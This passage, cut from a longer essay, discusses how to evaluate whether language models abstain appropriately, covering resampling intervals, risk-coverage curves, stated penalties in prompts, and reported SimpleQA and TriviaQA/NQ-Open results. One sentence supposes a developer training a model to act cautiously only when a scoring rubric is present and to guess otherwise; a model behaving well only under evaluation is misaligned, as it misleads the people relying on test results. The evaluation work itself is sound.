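4. Record the difference between the curves at each coverage.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. At each coverage, the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval for the gap.

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions at full coverage. One gets 530 right and the other gets 500, including 450 that both get right. The gap is 3 points. If we treated the two scores as independent, the standard error of the gap would be 2.2 points, too large to rule out chance. But because the models answered the same questions, we can compare them question by question. Only the 130 questions that exactly one model got right then contribute to the gap, and the standard error falls to 1.1 points.

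Resampling questions captures only one source of uncertainty. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) compared abstention methods at roughly equal coverage on six small open models and calculated its intervals from 1,000 resamples of 700 test questions. It trained each method only once per model, so the intervals don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

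Drawing more resamples of a test set doesn't add evidence, because the resamples contain no new data. Traub and colleagues drew 500 resamples of each test set and applied a significance test to the 500 pairs of results, correcting for multiple comparisons. With enough resamples, almost any difference would pass such a test. Their results show that the rankings are stable for those images, but not that they would hold on a new set.

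Pointwise intervals, which are calculated separately at each coverage, can't establish dominance over the whole curve. Each interval has a 95% chance of containing the true gap at its coverage, but the chance that all of them do is lower. With 20 independent intervals, at least one would miss 64% of the time. Points on a curve aren't independent, because the 50 most confident answers are also among the 100 most confident. The real figure is therefore lower than 64% but above 5%.

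Pointwise intervals that all lie above zero would be good evidence that one model leads at every coverage tested. Intervals near the left edge almost never lie above zero, because both curves start at the origin and the gap between them shrinks towards zero there. Model Z dominates X, but they tie at 20% coverage, so no amount of data would move the interval there above zero. An interval that includes zero is compatible with either a tie or a small crossing.

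A more realistic aim is to show that one model is never worse by more than some small margin. This takes a simultaneous band, which has a 95% chance of containing the true gap at every coverage at once. The tester can build one by expressing the error at each coverage in standard errors, recording the largest error in each resample, and making the band wide enough to cover this largest error in 95% of the resamples. If the whole band lies above −1 point, for example, the model is unlikely to be more than one point worse at any coverage. Provost and Fawcett called the choice of suitable confidence bands for ROC curves an open issue. They drew bands for users with a fixed limit on false alarms, who need to know only how high the curve is at that limit. Similarly, someone who has decided to run a language model at 40% coverage needs only the interval at 40%.

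## Whether a model chooses the right point on its own curve

A risk–coverage curve shows how a model would perform at every acceptance threshold, but someone has to choose the threshold. Most people who use a chatbot never see a confidence score and can't set a threshold, so they get whatever mix of answers and abstentions the model produces by default.

In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. All three models gave wrong answers, such as "Perfect Guard Group Buy", instead of abstaining. A good confidence score might have put these answers near the bottom of each model's list, ranked by confidence, and the curves would then look fine even though the person asking had received a false answer.

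### The case for judging the shipped point

On this view, a model's native operating point matters more than its curve, because deciding when to answer is half the task. With a curve, the tester makes that decision instead, and can pick the best threshold after seeing the grades. Anyone who chooses a model because of its curve needs access to a confidence score, graded questions for setting the threshold, and a reason to think future questions will resemble them, but few users have any of these.

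The constructed Model X shows how much a score can depend on the threshold. With a penalty of L = 3, its best score is 16 points per 100 questions, at 20% or 40% coverage. If its developer ships it with no threshold, its curve is the same, but it answers everything, gets 50 right and 50 wrong, and scores −100.

A model can lose points in two ways. In a ranking failure, the confidence score puts some wrong answers above right ones, so no threshold can separate them. In a threshold failure, the model operates at one point on its curve when another would score higher. Model X would score 50 with a perfect ranking and a perfect threshold. Its imperfect ranking lowers that by 34 points, to 16, and shipping it without a threshold lowers it by another 116, to −100.

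A system that withholds every answer scores 0, so a negative score always means that the system set its threshold badly, however well or poorly it ranks its answers. A system with a positive score may also have set its threshold badly.

A developer can change a threshold in a minute, while a better ranking may take months of work. Judging models by their shipped points could therefore put the better model second because of a trivial mistake. This objection is fair if the developer knows where the threshold should go, but experiments with stated penalties and with filters suggest that this is often hard to know.

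### Stating the penalty in the prompt

An open rubric tests the model's own choice by telling it how errors and abstentions are scored and letting it decide whether to answer. For a penalty of L = 1, Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model that a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one −1, so it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. The prompt can instead state the equivalent credit for abstaining, which is 75% of the credit for a correct answer when the penalty is 3. Kalai and colleagues used the credit version in their main experiment because they found its incentives simpler to understand. A small check with penalties suggested similar performance.

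When a test doesn't state its scoring rule, a model can lose points by abstaining too often or too rarely, even if it judges its own knowledge accurately. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying how large the differences are. The specification therefore doesn't determine whether a model should answer when it has a 60% chance of being right.

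A tester can get several operating points without a confidence score by repeating the test with different stated penalties. This works with any model that accepts a prompt, including commercial models that return only text.

These points may not lie on any curve that a threshold could produce. A threshold only selects which answers to keep from a fixed list, but a new instruction can change the answers themselves. A model might skip a question when the penalty for errors is low and answer it when the penalty is high. Its coverage could even rise with the penalty. In all but one case in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose.

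### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one condition the prompt contained only the question. In the others it also stated a rubric equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9, which puts the break-even confidence at 0, 50%, 75% or 90%. (The guide to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, lists GPT-5.2 where the paper has GPT-5, so it isn't certain which of the two they tested.)

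They also tried a simple filter on each model:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model sees both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the system gives the first answer. If not, it abstains.

The table shows the results when the prompt contained only the question. The correct rates are published. The other columns are calculated from the published scores at L = 0 and L = 1, so they may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

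| Model | Filter | Correct (C) | Incorrect (I) | Coverage (A) | Risk (I / A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 71% | 28% | 99% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 61% | 9% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | No | 49% | 44% | 93% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 42% | 14% | 56% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | No | 49% | 47% | 96% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 36% | 15% | 51% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 37% | 30% | 67% | 45% |
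| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 34% | 20% | 54% | 37% |

The filter lowered every model's accuracy because it can only withhold answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed about 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions, so it is worth using if the penalty for a wrong answer is above about 0.5. That threshold is about 0.4 for Grok 4, 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.2 for GPT-5.

The next table compares scores with and without a stated rubric, in points per 100 questions. Each cell gives the published score without the filter, then with it.

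| Model | L = 0, not stated | L = 0, stated | L = 1, not stated | L = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

With a stated rubric, every model scored higher with the filter, and Kalai and colleagues report the same result at L = 3 and L = 9. They conclude that open rubrics would consistently encourage developers to adopt the filter.

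Abstaining is pointless at L = 0, so the team replaced the consistency check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The gains of one or two points at L = 0 come from that choice, not from abstaining, and the same step might also have raised accuracy when the prompt stated no rubric. The experiment still shows that a system given the rules can guess under one rubric, abstain under another, and score well on both.

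Claude Opus 4.5, which had skipped about a third of the questions, gained the most accuracy from being told to guess. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, while GPT-5's rose from 49% to 50%. If Claude Opus 4.5 then answered nearly everything, about 27% of its extra answers were right. The gap between the two models shrank from 12 points to 4, for the same reason that GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini when both had to guess.

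Stating the penalty also changed the ranking at L = 1. When the prompt contained only the question, Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 7 points, followed by GPT-5 with 5 and Grok 4 with 2. When the prompt stated the rubric, the order of these three reversed, with Grok 4 on 22, GPT-5 on 18 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 14. Some of the gaps between models are small, but Grok 4 gained 20 points. It answered almost everything by default, so its native point did not show that it could abstain selectively when told the penalty.

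### Higher penalties

At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the filter, so each would have scored higher by never answering. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence.

The negative scores at L = 3 mean that each model got over a quarter of its answers wrong, although the rubric implied answering only when more than 75% sure. At L = 9, each got over a tenth wrong. These are threshold failures, since a stricter threshold was always available. The scores alone don't show how much poor ranking also contributed.

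The filter provides some evidence. The answers to the bare question don't depend on the penalty, so we can rescore them at L = 3 using the rates in the first table. Rounding could move the results by up to 2.5 points.

| Model | L = 3, not stated, no filter | L = 3, not stated, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | −83 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | −92 | −9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −53 | −26 |

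Gemini 3 Pro scored about 34 with the filter and no knowledge of the penalty, but below zero when the prompt stated the penalty and there was no filter. It could therefore produce enough information to choose a far better operating point, but didn't use it when answering once. This isn't purely a threshold failure, because the filter relies on a second answer that the model didn't have without the filter. Even the filter isn't enough for Claude Opus 4.5. At L = 9, the same calculation puts all four filtered systems below zero, from about −20 for Gemini 3 Pro to −146 for Claude Opus 4.5.

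These results are not a controlled comparison of the four models, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They used default settings and didn't equalise costs. According to *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, the Grok 4 runs cost $949.52 and the Claude Opus 4.5 runs $154.40, so the models may have done very different amounts of reasoning.

Open rubrics also require many answers to get a few points on a model's curve. The team needed ten answers per question from each model, two in each of the five conditions, plus the consistency checks. A full curve may need only one answer per question.

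### When the stated penalty has little effect

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), by contrast, found that models responded little to a stated penalty. It varied the penalty in the prompt from 0.1 to 100, which moves the break-even confidence from 9% to 99%. Across models and datasets, neither the models' stated confidence nor their decisions to answer changed much. They kept answering at high penalties, and their scores dropped heavily as a result.

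This threshold failure is more severe than the one in the four-model experiment, where the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. The difference may be due to the models or the wording of the rubric.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* found a similar lack of response in Qwen3-14B, an open model, tested with its reasoning mode off. The prompt told it to answer only if its probability of being right was above a stated threshold. On 200 TriviaQA questions, its coverage was 78.0% at a threshold of 0.60 and 75.0% at 0.95. Its risk stayed at about 44%, although it should be no more than 5% at the 0.95 threshold.

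The researchers then tried using reinforcement learning to train the model to respond to the threshold. In both versions they checked, raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 still cut coverage by only about two percentage points. None of the training changes they compared gave a consistent improvement over three runs. They point out that if all the sampled responses to a question are answers, a higher threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so comparing the responses gives the model no reason to abstain.

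### A learned filter for Qwen3-14B

The same study had more success with filters, which leave the decision to a separate step. It used three, all on the same answers from Qwen3-14B:

- The first takes the model's P(True) at face value and releases an answer if it is above the stated threshold.
- A calibrated version converts P(True) into a more realistic probability, using a formula fitted to 500 graded TriviaQA questions.
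- A learned filter is a small add-on to the model, trained on 8,000 graded answers to predict from the question and answer whether the answer is right. The researchers calibrated it on the same 500 questions.

The main test used 2,000 other TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. At threshold t, a right answer earned 1 − t, a wrong one lost t, and an abstention earned 0. This is the fixed-penalty score multiplied by 1 − t, so the two scores rank systems in the same order at any one threshold. The table gives averages over the two thresholds, with scores in points per 100 questions. Risk is total errors divided by total answers.

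| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open risk | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
| P(True) | 71.0% | 35.7% | −7.5 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −22.9 |
| P(True), calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Learned filter, calibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |
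| Always abstain | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0 |

The two P(True) rows show the effect of a badly chosen threshold almost in isolation. Calibration doesn't change the order of the answers, so both filters have the same risk–coverage curve and the same AUROC, 0.78 on TriviaQA. One scores −7.5 and the other 2.4 only because their thresholds put them at different points on that curve.

The learned filter also improved the ranking, with an AUROC of 0.85. On average, it answered more questions than the calibrated P(True) filter at a lower risk, but the averages combine two quite different results. At a threshold of 0.65, risk fell from 23.0% with P(True) to 16.2% with the learned filter. Coverage was almost equal (40.2% and about 41%), so better ranking must explain most of that improvement.

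At the stricter setting of 0.85, P(True) released two of the 2,000 answers, both right. The learned filter released 20.9% of them, with a risk of 11.3%. Nearly all of the rise in average coverage comes from this setting.

Extra graded data doesn't explain the gain. Using the same 8,000 grades only to rescale P(True) left the score at 2.4. The learned filter led this calibrated version of P(True) by 1.8 points, with a 99% interval from 1.0 to 2.6.

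On the panel of 200 TriviaQA questions, the learned filter also responded to the threshold in a way the prompted model didn't. The last column shows 1 − t, the highest risk at which a system can avoid a negative score.

| Threshold (t) | Coverage, prompt only | Risk, prompt only | Coverage, learned filter | Risk, learned filter | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 78.0% | 44.2% | 45.7% | 16.1% | 40% |
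| 0.65 | 78.5% | 44.6% | 42.3% | 14.2% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 78.0% | 44.2% | 33.5% | 10.9% | 25% |
| 0.85 | 77.0% | 44.8% | 18.8% | 7.1% | 15% |
| 0.90 | 75.5% | 43.0% | 10.3% | 1.6% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75.0% | 43.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 5% |

At five of the six thresholds, the learned filter's cut-off for that threshold scored at least as well as any of its other five cut-offs would have. At t = 0.75, for example, its own cut-off gives about 4.7 points per 100 questions, while the cut-off meant for 0.65 would have given 4.6 and the one for 0.85 would have given 3.4. The exception is t = 0.95, where the filter was a little too strict. These comparisons are rough because there are only 200 questions, but they suggest that the filter had few threshold failures left on TriviaQA.

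### Taking the threshold to another test

The researchers used the TriviaQA calibration unchanged on NQ-Open, where the learned filter scored −1.2, worse than a system that always abstains. At a threshold of 0.65, a system loses points if more than 35% of its answers are wrong, and 45.7% of the filter's were. At 0.85, the limit was 15%, and 33.8% were wrong. Probabilities that worked well on TriviaQA were much too high for the NQ-Open questions.

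The learned filter's ranking had degraded less. Its AUROC on NQ-Open was 0.79, slightly higher than P(True)'s on TriviaQA, where the calibrated P(True) filter scored above zero. Someone who looked only at AUROC would have expected the learned filter to be useful on both tests.

The study also tested the six cut-offs on 200 NQ-Open questions, where the learned filter's risk never fell below 34.9%. From those results, we can calculate that the best of the six would have scored about 0.5 points per 100 questions at t = 0.60 and about zero at t = 0.65. At higher values of t, every cut-off loses points, so the best choice is to withhold every answer. A correct cut-off would therefore have prevented the negative score but earned almost nothing, because the filter didn't rank answers well enough to pick out a group that was reliable enough.

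The grading may also have been too strict. It counted an answer as right only if it matched a listed reference answer, apart from minor differences in form. The researchers reviewed 150 responses, with ChatGPT suggesting grades and one person checking each one. They found 40 correct answers that the automatic grading had marked wrong, 19 of them on NQ-Open. With these corrections, the learned filter's score on NQ-Open rose to −0.4, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 0.6. The filter may therefore be no worse than always abstaining, but there is no good evidence that it is better. Its lead over P(True) on TriviaQA barely changed.

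This result weakens the objection that a threshold is only a setting. Changing a threshold is easy, but choosing the right one takes graded examples of the questions people will ask, and the developer of a general chatbot doesn't know what those will be. Moon's P(True) threshold had a similar problem when applied to PopQA instead of TriviaQA. A curve measured on one test can overstate what a developer could achieve elsewhere, even if the confidence score still ranks answers well.

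The operating point a model chooses also doesn't transfer from one dataset to another. With the threshold in its prompt, Qwen3-14B answered 79.4% of the TriviaQA questions with a risk of 42.9%, but 57.1% of the NQ-Open questions with a risk of 74.1%. A reader who saw only the TriviaQA figures would badly underestimate how often the model's answers are wrong on NQ-Open.

### Users who state no penalty

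Users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues concede. An open rubric measures whether a model can adjust when someone tells it how serious an error would be. In an ordinary chat, the model has to work that out from the question.

The harm from a wrong answer varies a great deal. In their examples, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit, and overstating the limit is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student. They suggest that a test could leave the rubric unstated but score each question according to its context, which would measure whether a model recognises that some errors are serious. This would require putting numbers on the harms, which they acknowledge is difficult.

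How much the concession matters depends on who is using the model. A company that builds a medical or legal service on a model usually writes instructions that the model receives before every question. It can state the penalty there for all its users, so open-rubric results are close to what it would get. The closed-rubric result is the better guide for someone typing a question into a general chatbot. At L = 1, Claude Opus 4.5 beats Grok 4 under one rubric and loses to it under the other, so a tester can't substitute one result for the other.

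Open rubrics might still help the ordinary user indirectly. If a test gives every model instructions on when to guess, a developer who makes a model more cautious by default loses far fewer points than under plain accuracy. But a developer could train a model to be careful only when it is given a rubric, and leave it guessing everywhere else. The four-model experiment shows which choices would earn higher scores, but not how developers would respond.

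A model's native point describes one configuration at one time. GPT-5-mini's native coverage on SimpleQA, for example, differed by about 11 points between its two published runs. Reasoning settings can move the point, and so can hidden instructions or web search, which a chat app may add and an API test may leave out. A useful report of shipped behaviour therefore gives the correct and incorrect rates, along with the model version, settings and prompt that produced them.
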